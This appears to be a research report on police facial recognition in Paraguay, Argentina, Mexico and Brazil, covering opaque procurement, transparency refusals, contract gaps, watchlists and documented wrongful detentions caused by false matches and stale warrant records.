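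Street cameras in Paraguay are harder to trace. The police announced 154 new cameras in 2018, 44 of them with facial recognition. TEDIC found that public bodies often classified the equipment in later purchases as "office" or "educational" supplies. The telecommunications regulator also paid for surveillance cameras from a fund meant to bring telephone and internet services to poor and remote areas. Anyone who monitored only security spending would have missed these purchases.

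On 8 April 2019 Maricarmen Sequera, TEDIC's executive director, asked the Paraguayan state for its rules on using facial recognition, any human rights impact assessments and details of how it handled personal data. The state refused on grounds of national security. After six years of litigation the courts upheld the refusal, and in June 2026 TEDIC and two other organisations took the case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The organisations want Paraguay to carry out an impact assessment before it buys any surveillance technology that uses AI or biometric data.

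### Argentina bought Clearview AI as an investigation licence

On 20 October 2025 Argentina's national security ministry opened a direct purchase of a facial recognition licence, and the order took effect nine days later. The procurement records list only a software licence to support investigations under ForCIC, a cybercrime programme. The product was Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 70 billion images. A one-year licence cost US$33,500.

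Amnesty found the purchase by searching the national and city procurement sites for orders placed by security ministries and police forces between December 2023 and December 2025. It then studied the technical specifications, purchase orders and approvals for 11 of them, five national and six by the city of Buenos Aires. It chose these 11 to show a range of technologies, so they cannot be used to calculate total spending, and the search would have missed any secret purchases.

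| Buyer | Purchase | Award | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ministry | Clearview AI | Direct | 33,500 |
| National ministry | Maltego, for searching social media and other open sources | Direct | 239,013 |
| National ministry | Drones | Public tender | 551,685 |
| National ministry | Ground stations for drones | Public tender | 391,325 |
| National ministry | Credit and background records | Direct | 17,864 |
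| City of Buenos Aires | Camera points, processing and storage | Public tender | 27,077,219 |
| City of Buenos Aires | Connections for video devices | Public tender | 14,184,463 |
| City of Buenos Aires | Video image analysis and alerts | Public tender | 4,997,281 |
| City of Buenos Aires | Forensic software, including Clearview AI | Public tender | 828,916 |
| City of Buenos Aires | Electrical maintenance for camera points | Public tender | 810,956 |
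| City of Buenos Aires | Credit and background records | Public tender | 93,805 |

The national ministry spent US$1.2 million on five purchases. Clearview AI accounted for less than 3% of that, but it is the only one of the five that Amnesty classes as facial recognition. A review of only the large contracts would have missed it.

A single contract can also grow well beyond its original size. The city first ordered 150 camera points in October 2024 and added 700 more through two extensions by May 2025, so anyone who read only the original order would have seen less than a fifth of the total.

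In November 2025 the city bought a licence for Clearview AI as part of an order for "digital forensics". In March 2026 it told Amnesty that neither its government nor its police was using the product, because court orders still required the city to suspend facial recognition. It is unclear why the city bought the licence while those orders were in force.

Amnesty wrote that it had no evidence of how the national forces use Clearview AI or under what rules, so press accounts that they have used it to cross-check data on protesters need separate support. Clearview AI did not answer Amnesty's letter. Anyone considering the purchase could have learned in advance that the French data protection authority had fined the company €20 million, and the Dutch authority €30.5 million, for collecting and processing facial images without a valid legal basis.

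### What officials refused to disclose, and whether secrecy was justified

Amnesty sent four information requests, three to the national security ministry and one to the city security ministry. It received replies to all four, most of them partial. In May 2025 Amnesty asked the national ministry about facial recognition technology, databases, contracts and evaluations. The ministry withheld part of the answer, citing the national security exception in Argentina's access to information law, and refused to discuss social media monitoring because intelligence activities are confidential by law. It also declined, on national security grounds, to say how it processes and stores street images from drones. A 2024 decree had widened the grounds for withholding information.

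The ministry explained that specialist officers of the federal police use facial recognition retrospectively, in ongoing investigations and with a court's authorisation, and that the system does not run permanently on the streets. However, its reply of February 2026 did not name the companies that supplied the software, although its purchase of Clearview AI had appeared on the state's procurement site a little over three months earlier. Withholding the names could not keep that purchase secret, but it left unclear whether Clearview AI was the software the federal police were using.

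Some secrecy is reasonable. Naming the cameras that run face matching on a given day could help a fugitive avoid them, and so could publishing a police protocol that explains how patrols respond. The case for secrecy is weaker for the locations of ordinary cameras, which the city of Buenos Aires also withholds on public safety grounds. In October 2025 Amnesty and local groups mapped the cameras around the National Congress using Google Street View, and people who want to avoid a camera can do the same.

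ADC asked the city to release the source code and explain in detail how the algorithm worked. The city refused, citing exceptions in its information and security laws. A supplier may have a legitimate interest in keeping its code private, and reading the code would not show how often the software confuses two strangers. Test results would show this without revealing the code, so ADC's unanswered questions about error rates were more important than its request for the code.

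Secrecy is hardest to justify for the similarity threshold and the impact assessment. São Paulo published its threshold and continued to stop wanted people. It is hard to see how a fugitive in Asunción could use an assessment of the effects on privacy. If some paragraphs of such an assessment described police tactics, the ministry could remove them and publish the rest.

ODIA won a first ruling ordering Buenos Aires to answer its questions in full, but it was still waiting for the appeal when it filed its larger lawsuit against the SRFP in 2020. By then, the system had already been used for the last time.

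### Contract terms that would have mattered

The most obvious omission from the Buenos Aires contract is a limit on false matches. The limit would have needed a clear definition, such as false alerts per 100,000 faces scanned, and separate results for women, children and different ethnic groups. The city should then have had the installed cameras independently tested before paying, but the fixed launch date, 20 days away, left no time for a test.

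Such a limit would not have helped the 263 people with stale warrants. A useful term for them would have kept each name off the live list until someone had confirmed with the court that the warrant was still in force. A software supplier cannot promise that, so the city would have needed an agreement with the national justice ministry, which runs CONARC, and with the courts that fill it in. The requirements that ADC lists do not cover the accuracy of the list, although the ministry later named the list as the main source of errors.

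In 2019, nobody outside the monitoring centre could have known how important its access logs would become. That year the ministry told ADC that only the centre's staff could use the system and that ordinary disciplinary rules covered misuse. Those rules can be enforced only if it is clear who did what. When court-appointed experts examined the computers in 2022, they found 356 manual deletions, and the matching log files were also missing. They also found several user accounts that they could not link to a real person, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The contract could have required named accounts and a copy of the log that the police could not delete.

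The clearest omission is the right to audit the software, because judges later made an audit one of the conditions for restarting the SRFP. By then the city depended on a proprietary product. It would not name the company that supplied the face matching, and an employee of the integrator would not discuss the algorithm in court. In April 2019, before it had paid anything, the city could have made inspection by independent experts a condition of the sale.

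## Mexico: what information requests and official bulletins reveal

C5, Mexico City's command centre, often publishes how many cameras it has, but its bulletins rarely mention facial recognition. Most of what outsiders know about face matching in the capital comes from information requests and rulings by the city's transparency institute, InfoCDMX. The states of Coahuila and Aguascalientes are better documented because a digital rights group spent years asking about them.

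### Mexico City: a growing network and one market

In September 2025, C5 (2025) counted 83,414 cameras in Mexico City and planned to add 30,400 by the end of the year, two on each of 15,200 new street pillars. By June 2026 it had 119,653, 43% more in under nine months. Mejía (2026), in *C5 CDMX multiplica 14 veces cámaras de vigilancia en 15 años*, reports 14-fold growth over 15 years, which implies that the city started with about 8,500. C5 counted 14,472 cameras at sites related to the World Cup, such as tourist areas, sports venues and fan festivals.

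*Nuevas cámaras en CDMX que leen la placa* (Martínez Gil, 2026) reports that C5's cameras can read number plates and detect vehicles reported stolen.

The clearest evidence of face matching concerns the Central de Abasto, a wholesale food market with 90,000 workers and more than 500,000 visitors a day. On 31 July 2019 someone sent C5 a 17-point request about facial recognition, covering purchases, tests, databases, camera locations and legal basis. InfoCDMX (2020) reproduced the answers in a later ruling. C5 said it had signed a contract for a command centre at the market, with facial recognition cameras and the software to run them. None of the cameras was working, and C5 expected them to start in 2020. It had not begun buying facial recognition for public transport or police vehicles and had no plans to analyse behaviour or emotions.

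The market's command centre opened on 2 January 2020 with 636 cameras. C5's *Inauguración Centro de Comando y Control de la Central de Abasto (C2-CEDA)* (2020) quotes the head of C5 as saying that the market would be the first place in the city to use facial recognition. He used the future tense, so the software may not have been matching faces that day.

Two years later, someone asked how many criminal investigations facial recognition at the market had led to since January 2020. C5 referred the requester to the police and the prosecutors, who each said the other should answer. In March 2022 InfoCDMX (2022) upheld the police's answer. The requester received no number, so the exchange doesn't show how many investigations, if any, the system had led to. C5 certainly bought face matching for the market and probably installed it, but how much anyone has used it is unknown.

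C5 named a city law on technology for public security as the legal basis for any video surveillance system. It said the law makes the police ministry responsible for operating the cameras and analysing the footage. C5 had no manual or protocol for facial recognition in 2019, because the system was not yet running.

### The metro, the police and the airport

For the metro, the main evidence is C5's 2019 statement that it had not started any purchase of facial recognition software. That covers only C5, and the metro or the police could have bought software themselves. C5 did train metro and Metrobús staff as dispatchers, but that doesn't involve face matching.

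In *Cámaras con Inteligencia Artificial para las vías públicas de la CdMx*, Guzmán Arenas describes people watching Mexico City's video feeds for anything unusual and proposes adding AI to help them. This suggests that the network relied mainly on human watchers when he wrote, though it does not rule out a separate face-matching tool in one police unit.

Mexico City's airport has the most explicit plan. OECD's *AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras to Monitor Mexico City Airport* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and risks, links to a news report that the airport would activate Navy-controlled cameras to identify number plates, suspicious behaviour and faces on a "blacklist". The OECD classed the project as a hazard because the cameras were only planned and nobody had reported any harm.

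In February 2026, C5 announced an agreement with the airport for 58 new cameras around its perimeter (C5, 2026). The airport's director, Admiral Juan José Padilla Olmos, said these would be in addition to 1,200 cameras to be installed in the terminals. The bulletin does not mention face matching. Both accounts could be correct if the "blacklist" cameras are among those 1,200, but neither shows that the blacklist cameras were running by late 2026. It is also unclear who would put people on the blacklist and whether a court would be involved.

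Felipe Ángeles, another international airport that serves the capital, already uses a different kind of matching. *No nos vean la cara* (Pietrasanta, Macías and Narváez, 2025), a study for the Mexican digital rights group R3D, describes a system that enrols passengers and later verifies their identity. The system does not search for wanted people, although the airport builds up a collection of faces.

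### The case for the cameras, and their limits

C5's head, Salvador Guerrero Chiprés, argues that the network deters crime and speeds up emergency response. Before the World Cup, he called it the most robust video surveillance system of any host city in the three countries. C5 (2025) also defends the system's security, listing tiered credentials, multi-factor authentication, encryption and the ability to trace each session. Traceable sessions would be an advantage over the untraceable user accounts in Buenos Aires, but only if someone outside C5 can inspect the logs.

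*La fortaleza capitalina*, a study by El Colegio de México, gives a favourable overall assessment of the city's security policies from 1994 to 2024. The researchers thanked the police and C5 for supplying valuable information. This cooperation gave them data that outsiders rarely see, but it also made them depend on the bodies they were assessing. Their overall assessment of 30 years of policy does not measure what the cameras contributed, let alone face matching.

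Biometric Update's *Flawed investigations, camera limitations plague Mexico City's surveillance system* reported in 2023 that the city's cameras could not capture faces precisely and that weak police investigations limited their value. The first problem is plausible because C5 mounts many of its cameras on poles 9 or 20 metres high, so faces appear small and at a steep angle. The number of cameras suitable for face matching is therefore probably well below 119,653. The newer street pillars may give better images, but one of the two cameras on each has a 360-degree view, which spreads its pixels over a wide scene.

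Age is a smaller problem. Martínez Gil reports that 6,182 cameras are reaching the end of their useful life, about 5% of the network.

Better cameras would not fix poor investigations, because even a correct match gives the police only a name and a place. An investigator still has to find the person and build a case. Marcelo Ebrard, who hoped to run for president in 2024, promised cameras across the country that would recognise faces, guns, number plates and gaits, but these cameras would have sent more leads to the same investigators.

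### Coahuila: "in testing" while it looked for fugitives

R3D obtained much of its information on Coahuila and Aguascalientes through formal requests and appeals. It combined the answers with contracts, press reports and an investigation by the journalists Federico Pérez Villoro and Paloma Robles. The EU helped pay for the study. R3D opposes the technology, so its legal conclusions are a campaigner's. The study's figures are easier to trust because most come from the governments' own documents and statements.

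| | Coahuila state | Aguascalientes city | Aguascalientes state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Presented April 2019; "in testing" 2020–2022 | January 2019 | November 2020 |
| Main supplier | Dahua (Chinese) | Integra (Mexican), with Hikvision cameras | SYM Servicios Integrales, with software from CityShob (Israeli) |
| Initial cost, in pesos | 600 million (estimate) | 53 million | 728 million |
| Cameras | About 1,300, a third with facial recognition | 200, with facial recognition at 30 points | More than 3,000; the share with facial recognition is unclear |
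| Watchlist | Fugitives and missing people; details withheld | Not reported | 119 records in October 2021 |
| Results made public | 8 homicides and about 60 other crimes "solved" | One arrest | None reported |

The costs for the two states cover command centres and other equipment as well as facial recognition. R3D gives no count of alerts for any of the three systems, and without one nobody can work out how often the software was wrong.

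Miguel Riquelme, then governor of Coahuila, presented the state's facial recognition system in April 2019 and said the state would not be experimenting, because the technology had already worked well in Chinese cities. Yet when R3D sent information requests between 2020 and 2022, the state replied that the technology was still being tested. Riquelme himself claimed the system had solved eight homicides and about 60 lesser crimes during the test phase.

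The state also used the system to look for real people. The US government asked Coahuila's security ministry to find Jose Felan, wanted for damage during the Minneapolis protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and his partner Mena Yousif, wanted for helping him escape. Pérez Villoro saw a photograph of a woman in a hijab during a visit to one of the command centres, and later learned that she was Yousif. According to R3D, the system located the couple. The New York Times reported the case in August 2021, when the state was still describing the system as a test, even though police were already acting on its results.

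The director of the state's command centres said that the tests used "exception lists" of fugitives and missing people. The security ministry withheld all information on how it compiled, maintained and evaluated the databases. The state also withheld purchase documents, technical specifications, camera locations and the similarity threshold.

Governor Manolo Jiménez Salinas wanted to connect the system to the national police database and the electoral institute's records, which would make most adults searchable. But the director of the command centres said it lacked the computing power to search databases of that size in real time. If the director was right, this limit was protecting residents' anonymity, and a budget increase could remove it.

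R3D also asked how the state had chosen the camera sites, and the ministry answered that it had chosen the places where most crimes occurred. Pérez Villoro and Robles found that only one of the regions with facial recognition cameras had seen crime rise since 2018. Both can be true, since a place can have a lot of crime without an increase. The state could settle the matter by publishing the crime figures it used.

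Accounts of Dahua's role appear to conflict in a similar way. An official said that the company's staff had talked about adapting the algorithm to Mexican faces by training it on them. The ministry told R3D that it shared no data from the system with any company. Both statements could be true if Dahua used faces from elsewhere or never carried out the training.

R3D writes that the system recorded 44.7 million face captures of people at feminist protests that began in September 2020. Coahuila has only about three million inhabitants, so this cannot be a count of protesters. The figure must include repeated captures of the same people, and it probably also covers passers-by over a longer period.

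Coahuila's governor announced in December 2023 that new checkpoints on the roads into the state would have cameras that read plates and recognise faces. When R3D published its study in May 2025, the state congress had not debated either of two bills to regulate the technology. The ministry relied instead on a 2016 technical standard for video surveillance that does not mention biometric data.

### Aguascalientes: a list of 119 people

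Aguascalientes disclosed more than Coahuila, but only after R3D appealed. The state said its watchlist held 119 records in October 2021, each with a name, date of birth, photograph and the reference of the request that prompted it. It also confirmed that it had not studied the system's effects on rights, that no outsider had audited the system, and that it did not notify the people it identified.

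The list of 119 people is much shorter than Argentina's CONARC. Software that confused two strangers once in a million comparisons would flag about one innocent passer-by in 8,400 with this list and one in 25 with CONARC. The system looks expensive for such a short list, but the state bought a whole command centre.

Prosecutors, state and municipal police, civil protection staff and medical services all had access to the system. The supplier had indirect access for repairs, which could be done remotely. The ministry kept no record of the supplier's access, so no document would show whether anyone at the company had copied the watchlist.

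The state awarded the contract to SYM Servicios Integrales without an open tender. The company had earlier been an intermediary in the sale of Italian spyware to the state of Puebla, whose government used it against political opponents. SYM won a second direct contract in 2022, worth 51 million pesos. In 2023 the state awarded a contract for an upgrade and maintenance until 2025, worth 129 million pesos, to another company, Blindajes Urbanos. The three contracts total 908 million pesos.

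For the upgrade, the state asked for automatic alerts when a camera saw someone on a list of wanted people or someone with specific characteristics. The second kind of alert needs no name, so the watchlist would no longer limit how many people the system could flag. The state also wanted to be able to move facial recognition licences between cameras, which could let any camera in the network match faces. It asked the supplier to maintain 90% "efficiency" in recognising faces. As with the 90% that Buenos Aires claimed, this figure means little unless the contract defines what it measures.

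The city of Aguascalientes runs a separate system. The only public information on its results is a 2019 press release about an arrest for attempted robbery. The city also credited the system with reducing the share of residents who felt unsafe by 8.7 percentage points. But the city had installed other cameras and opened new control centres around the same time, so face matching cannot account for the whole drop. In 2021 the city bought 400 more cameras and paid to connect private cameras at businesses and homes.

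On 8 March 2021, four months after the state system started, police addressed women at a feminist march by their full names. One activist said she didn't know how they had obtained her information. R3D presents this as a danger of facial recognition, but the link is uncertain because officers might have recognised people or searched social media. If they did use the software, either the activists were on the wanted list or police also had access to photographs of people who weren't. R3D found facial recognition cameras along the route of the 2024 march.

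The maintenance contract suggests that the state system was running until at least 2025. The public record that R3D assembled does not show whether the system was still matching faces in late 2026 or how many people were then on the list.

### The State of Mexico and Chihuahua

The State of Mexico, which surrounds much of the capital, planned to use facial recognition for the World Cup. El Cronista's *Adiós a los delincuentes* questioned whether a football tournament could justify scanning millions of faces. The data protection law the article cites bars the use of sensitive data without consent, except under an authorising law or in an emergency. The state had not disclosed whether it had carried out the compulsory impact assessment. The article describes a plan and is not evidence that the system scanned anyone during the tournament.

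The state's ordinary cameras are easier to trace. In September 2026, Radio Red's *C5 vigilará el Circuito Exterior Mexiquense en tiempo real* (2026) reported that the state's command centre, also called C5, would gain access to 185 cameras along a 118-kilometre motorway. A month later, the capital and the state agreed on a joint network of 6,590 cameras, according to Mejía's *C5 Metropolitano conectará 6 mil 590 cámaras de vigilancia* (2026). unomasuno's *C5 Metropolitano unirá 6 mil 590 cámaras entre CDMX y Edomex* (2026) reports that each command centre would see live video from up to one kilometre inside its neighbour's territory, along a 200-kilometre boundary.

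These announcements concern shared video, not face matching. But if one government connected its face-matching software to the joint network, it could check faces on streets that the other government polices. The agreement would need to specify whether either government may do this and whose watchlist applies.

Chihuahua, on the US border, has a surveillance platform called Centinela in Ciudad Juárez. A reader's comment on *Mexican Surveillance Company* (Schneier, 2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, cites Centinela as an example of pervasive surveillance, but this is an opinion and doesn't establish whether the platform was matching faces by late 2026. The 17 questions C5 received in 2019 would be a good template for finding out, especially those on the databases, the test results and the log of who has used the system.

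### What can a reader infer from an official answer?

When officials refuse a request on security grounds, they usually confirm that the document exists, because they have to identify what they are withholding. In 2019 C5 listed 14 parts it was withholding from Teléfonos de México's winning bid for the market's camera system, arguing that their release would help saboteurs. InfoCDMX pointed out that C5 had already published the tender's requirements on its own website, including 620 cameras, 60 days of video storage and facial recognition.

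InfoCDMX ordered C5 to release the bid's main technical annex with little more than the brands and versions redacted, and let C5 withhold the other parts for three years. This was a sensible compromise given the risk of sabotage, but without the brands and versions, outsiders could not look up the product's test results. The three years should have ended by early 2024 unless C5 extended them, so someone could now file a new request.

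A refusal that covers a whole subject is weaker evidence. Coahuila's refusal to release information about its databases suggests that they exist, but doesn't show how many there are, how large they are or what they contain. No refusal proves that a system works or that officials are hiding abuse.

When an agency says it has no records, the system may not exist, nobody may have written anything down, or officials may have searched in the wrong place. C5 told the 2019 requester that it had no documents on tests, databases or usage logs because it had not yet installed any facial recognition cameras. InfoCDMX rejected this answer in December 2020 and ordered a new search, because bidders had been required to submit material that might answer the questions and two relevant departments had not addressed them.

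The date of such an answer matters because an accurate "not yet" from 2019 could easily mislead someone who read it in 2021. The ruling came more than 16 months after the request, and only after the national transparency authority, which Mexico has since abolished, had sent the case back. By then the market's command centre had been open for 11 months.

Aguascalientes admitted that nobody documented the supplier's access. Officials should have kept that record, and its absence shows a gap in control, whether or not anyone misused the access.

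A reply that another body is responsible gives the least information and can be wrong. In another 2022 case, InfoCDMX overturned a reply to a request about the legal basis for installing cameras and ordered a new search by the offices that might hold the information.

Partial answers are often the most useful because an official has committed to something specific, but that also limits what they cover. The figure of 119 records, for example, describes one list in one month and cannot be applied to the upgraded system.

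On 7 March 2025 someone asked Mexico City's police for video of the street outside the science ministry on 3 and 4 March, saying that it concerned violations of the right to protest. The police replied on 19 March that they could not comply without exact times, and that C5 stores video for 7, 14 or 30 days, depending on which programme installed the camera. By then, any seven-day footage would have been gone unless someone had saved it. The requester had a separate letter stating that the police had saved the footage, and in May InfoCDMX (2025) modified the police's answer.

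Those storage periods also limit retrospective facial recognition. Police have at most 30 days to search video from these three programmes' cameras for a face, unless they preserve the footage. Any still images or face templates they extract could last much longer.

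## People detained by mistake: the case reports

Mexican agencies have released almost nothing about false alerts. The public knows more about mistakes in Argentina and Brazil, because people the police stopped talked to reporters, posted on social media or found a lawyer. Most of their accounts leave out details such as how long the person was held. Several are detailed enough to show which check failed, and the software was not always at fault.

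### Buenos Aires: a namesake's warrant

In 2019 two police officers stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at Retiro, the main bus terminal in Buenos Aires. The SRFP had identified him as the man wanted for a 2016 robbery in Bahía Blanca, in the south of Buenos Aires province. Garay (2019), writing for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, reports that Ibarrola had never been there and tried to explain that there must be a mistake, but the police detained him.

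Police held Ibarrola for six days in brutal conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*, which summarises a Wired investigation. Garay writes that the error came to light while police were moving him to a provincial prison, but Biometric Update reports that this happened after he reached the city where the robbery had taken place. Neither account mentions compensation. After his release, Ibarrola told the TV channel A24 that they could have ruined his life and his family's.

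According to Biometric Update, Ibarrola was detained because he had the same name as a wanted man and someone had entered Ibarrola's identity number as the wanted man's. Garay blamed the recognition system, which was understandable in 2019.

This was a registry error, not a false match. The SRFP found each photograph by identity number, so a warrant with Ibarrola's number on it would have brought up his own picture. When he walked past the camera, the software correctly matched his face to it. A higher similarity threshold or a better algorithm would not have protected him.

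The usual checks would not have helped much either. An operator comparing the two faces would have seen the same man in both images. An officer reading his identity document would have found that the name and number matched those on the warrant. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at evidence from the robbery, such as fingerprints or a witness's description.

The warrant was wrong before any camera identified Ibarrola, and an ordinary identity check could have led to the same arrest. But he might have gone years without an officer checking his identity number, whereas a live camera checked him whenever he passed it.

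Biometric Update reports that database errors had led to 140 police checks or arrests by March 2020, when the city switched the SRFP off. It gives no names or times in custody. The figure may include both people stopped for a few minutes and people who, like Ibarrola, spent days in a cell.

The count of 140 is also hard to reconcile with the 263 alerts on stale warrants that the city's security ministry reported for the first six weeks alone. It may leave out stale warrants, or include only alerts after which officers stopped someone. It excludes false matches, which are not database errors, so it is not a total of the SRFP's mistakes.

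Errors in CONARC can also affect other cities. Mar del Plata later announced plans for live facial recognition and wanted to use the same register. Unless the courts and the justice ministry correct the entries, the police there could arrest someone over a namesake's warrant.

### Salvador and Aracaju: mistaken for someone else

A teenager in Salvador, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, appears to have been the victim of a false match. *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira* (Pereira, 2025) quotes an account of a November 2019 interview by the television station TV Itapoan with his mother, who stayed anonymous for her safety. According to that account, the boy was misidentified as a drug dealer from security camera images, and police stopped him in the metro and took him to a police station.

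His mother said he came home so shaken by police violence that he needed many minutes to calm down and tell her what had happened. Afterwards he was afraid to go to school or take the bus or metro. The account omits how long the police held him, how they discovered the mistake and whether anyone apologised. Without those details, a registry error remains possible, since a record pairing the dealer's name with the boy's photograph would have led to the same stop.

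In April 2024, João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, was at the final of the Sergipe state football championship in Aracaju's Lourival Batista stadium when the stadium's facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a fugitive. According to Rodrigues (2025), a reporter for the news agency Agência Brasil, military police took him to a room and searched him roughly. They checked all his documents and made him answer several questions to prove who he was before telling him why they had stopped him.

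Rodrigues does not say how long this took. Brasil de Fato calls it an arrest, while Rodrigues describes a search and an interrogation. Either way, a false match led to a wrongful detention. Bastos's documents cleared him because the warrant was in another man's name, but the same check would have made Ibarrola look guilty. If officers had asked Bastos for his papers before searching him, he might have been back in his seat within minutes.

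Bastos complained on social media, and the publicity led the state government to suspend the military police's use of the tool. According to press reports at the time, the police had used it to detain more than ten people. Rodrigues does not mention any compensation.

Police stopped a Black woman three times at a street festival in the same city after facial recognition identified her. During one of the stops, she wet herself from fear and embarrassment. Police took her away although she was innocent. *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), published by INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups that wants to ban police use of the technology, dates the case to 2024 but does not include how long she was held.

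The second and third stops should have been avoidable. Her face and the stored photograph had not changed, so the software would probably keep matching them until someone set it to ignore that pair. Either the officers had no way to report the mistake, or nobody reported it. According to Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation, the military police promised to review their protocols for future events.

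If the same system caused both detentions, two publicly known mistakes is a lot for a tool that police had used to detain little more than ten people.

### Rio de Janeiro: from the Maracanã to a dental clinic

Rio's military police tested facial recognition around the Maracanã football stadium in 2019. They detained 11 people, seven of them by mistake, according to a study by O Panóptico that Brasil de Fato cites. The summary does not give their names, how long the police held them or how the errors came to light.

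The system that Rio introduced that year also covered Copacabana beach. Cameras near the beach identified a local woman as a fugitive, and after a long discussion with the police chief it emerged that the real fugitive had been in prison for years. The software had matched the wrong face, and the list still included someone who was no longer at large. Correcting either error would have spared her the trip to the police station.

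The most detailed Brazilian account is that of Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant. The investigative news agency Agência Pública interviewed him and a witness, and Brasil de Fato republished its report. On 17 April 2024, three military police officers stopped Silva in a dental clinic in Bonsucesso, in the north of the city. They asked whether he was Natan, took his identity document and asked each other whether he was the man they wanted. By his account, they then held a gun to his back on the stairs, told him there was a warrant for his arrest and put him in a patrol car.

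In the car, the officers showed Silva a photograph of himself, apparently a week old, wearing a football shirt and holding a motorcycle helmet. After many phone calls they let him out, and he began filming while a lawyer friend advised him remotely. The officers finally showed him the picture that had prompted the stop. The man in it had a head wound and seemed to be inside a police station. Silva said it was someone else, and they eventually agreed. They pointed to a camera near Bonsucesso station and told him that facial recognition had identified him as a criminal.

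Even then, one officer wanted to take him to the police station over a discrepancy in his taxpayer number. Silva declined the ride and went later with legal help. His lawyer, Karla Romão, found nothing on his record and had the incident registered. The officers did not come to give their version of events. The report does not state how long the stop lasted.

If the officers' explanation is correct, this was a false match, but their explanation doesn't account for how they knew Silva's name. An alert for the injured man should have come with that man's name, so someone may have run a second search on Silva's face, or a record may have mixed up the two men. The military police told Agência Pública that they had found no activation of the facial recognition system in Bonsucesso on 17 April, but the photograph of Silva was a week old, so the alert could have come earlier.

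The force says it uses three filters: staff analyse the video, an officer approaches the person, and the police station confirms the identity and the warrant. Anyone who is not the wanted person should then go free immediately. At the clinic, the officers had Silva's document in their hands and already had doubts, but they kept treating him as a fugitive.

Reports of other Rio cases are less detailed. At New Year, police held a woman and soon released her. The civil police's warrant register, which relies on court data, was out of date, so her warrant was probably no longer valid. In April 2024 the system wrongly identified Daiane de Souza Melo as a wanted person at a state conference on racial equality. She coordinates racial equality policy in the nearby city of Nova Iguaçu, and later spoke about the incident at a state assembly hearing. Brasil de Fato does not describe the checks or how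 the police cleared her.

In November 2024 a facial recognition system in Rio wrongly identified an army soldier as a fugitive. INCLO attributes the error to officers who apparently did not follow their protocols, but it does not specify which step they missed, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was a false match or a registry error.

Access Now's *Manual da pessoa vigiada* (2024) advises people in this position and their families on how to deal with the courts after a false match and how to keep the situation from becoming dangerous. It also discusses comparing what the cameras recorded, which is useful to someone like Silva if nobody has deleted the images. The comparison could backfire after a registry error like the one in Ibarrola's case, because his face did match the photograph.

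### São Paulo: released after hours

*Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, Fernández Barrio's March 2026 report for the news agency AFP, describes two mistaken detentions by Smart Sampa without naming either person. In December, the system confused one of them, an 80-year-old retiree, with a rapist, and the retiree spent hours under arrest. The report does not explain how the police realised their mistake, but the cause was most likely a false match.

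INCLO describes what may be the same case. Cameras at a public health clinic in São Paulo misidentified an 80-year-old Black man as a white man accused of rape, and the police released him after ten hours. INCLO cites a news story from April 2025, so either AFP has the month wrong or the system made almost the same mistake twice.

If INCLO is right about the two men's skin colour, the failure of the human checks is harder to excuse than the software's error, because an operator and the officers at the clinic each had a chance to compare the faces. On 20 May 2025, about five weeks after the story appeared, the municipal guard approved the operating procedure that requires an operator to make that comparison.

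The other person in AFP's report was a patient at a mental health centre. In November, armed police burst in while a group was attending therapy and handcuffed the patient. They released the patient after hours at a police station, and the authorities said the arrest warrant was no longer valid. Smart Sampa's operators are supposed to catch invalid warrants before sending a patrol, but they cannot do so if the court has not updated the database. The city government argues that such cases are the judiciary's responsibility.

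Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that nobody had remained in prison by mistake because the people were released. His statement does not address whether the police detained the wrong people in the first place. The retiree and the patient each lost hours, and the report mentions no compensation for either.

INCLO also lists the case of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition identified at a health clinic. According to press reports, police handled her aggressively and she gave birth prematurely. INCLO does not say that the identification was wrong, so the case does not belong in a count of errors, though police can also do serious harm when the match is correct.

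### Where "more than half of stops" comes from

Claims that such mistakes are the norm are often cited. A May 2025 report by the research centre CESeC and Brazil's federal public defenders (DPU), for example, said that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted in mistaken identifications. Rodrigues quotes this sentence without naming a system, city or year. The survey behind the report includes no answer from Sergipe, where police had stopped Bastos.

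The closest match is the 2019 test at the Maracanã, where seven of 11 detentions (64%) were mistakes. O Panóptico, which produced that study, is a CESeC project, so the report's researchers would have known the figure. The link is an inference, as neither organisation is on record making it. If it is correct, the claim covers one police force's trial around one stadium in 2019, and its present tense and national scope are misleading.

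Eleven people are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all such stops, the true share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 89%.

Later figures are much lower. Brasil de Fato reports that in 2024 Major Agdan Fernandes, who runs technology infrastructure at the Rio police command centre, told the state assembly that false positives had run at 9% to 10% for stops since police began using their current system on 31 December 2023. Police had made 330 arrests with it. In São Paulo, AFP calculated from official reports that the city had to release just over 8% of the people arrested as fugitives in the first year. Both figures come from the operators, who have a reason to keep them low, and the definitions may differ. Still, it would take a great deal of concealment to account for a drop from above 50% to below 10%.

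"More than half" therefore describes the Maracanã trial fairly well, but not Brazil in 2025. Even so, 9% is not reassuring when any mistake can lead to police drawing a gun on someone in a waiting room.

### Why cases cannot give an error rate

One well-documented case is enough to refute an official's claim that human checks catch every error before anyone is detained. A case can also show what needs fixing, even if no one knows how common the error is. Silva's case shows the need for better records of alerts, and Ibarrola's shows the need for a way to correct CONARC.

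CESeC's list of known failures gives only a minimum count of mistaken detentions, and probably a very low one. It contains 24 cases nationwide between 2019 and April 2025, according to Rodrigues. If Fernandes's percentage refers to stops or arrests, Rio's military police alone had made roughly 30 to 37 mistakes in under a year, using 137 cameras, by the time of the 2024 hearing.

Dividing the 24 cases by total arrests would not give a reliable error rate, because CESeC's count of 509 arrests, reported by Rápido no Ar, stops in 2022 and is also incomplete. O Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento* explains how researchers find and classify projects, using news, official gazettes, social media and information requests, but it has no equivalent rules for deciding what counts as an error.

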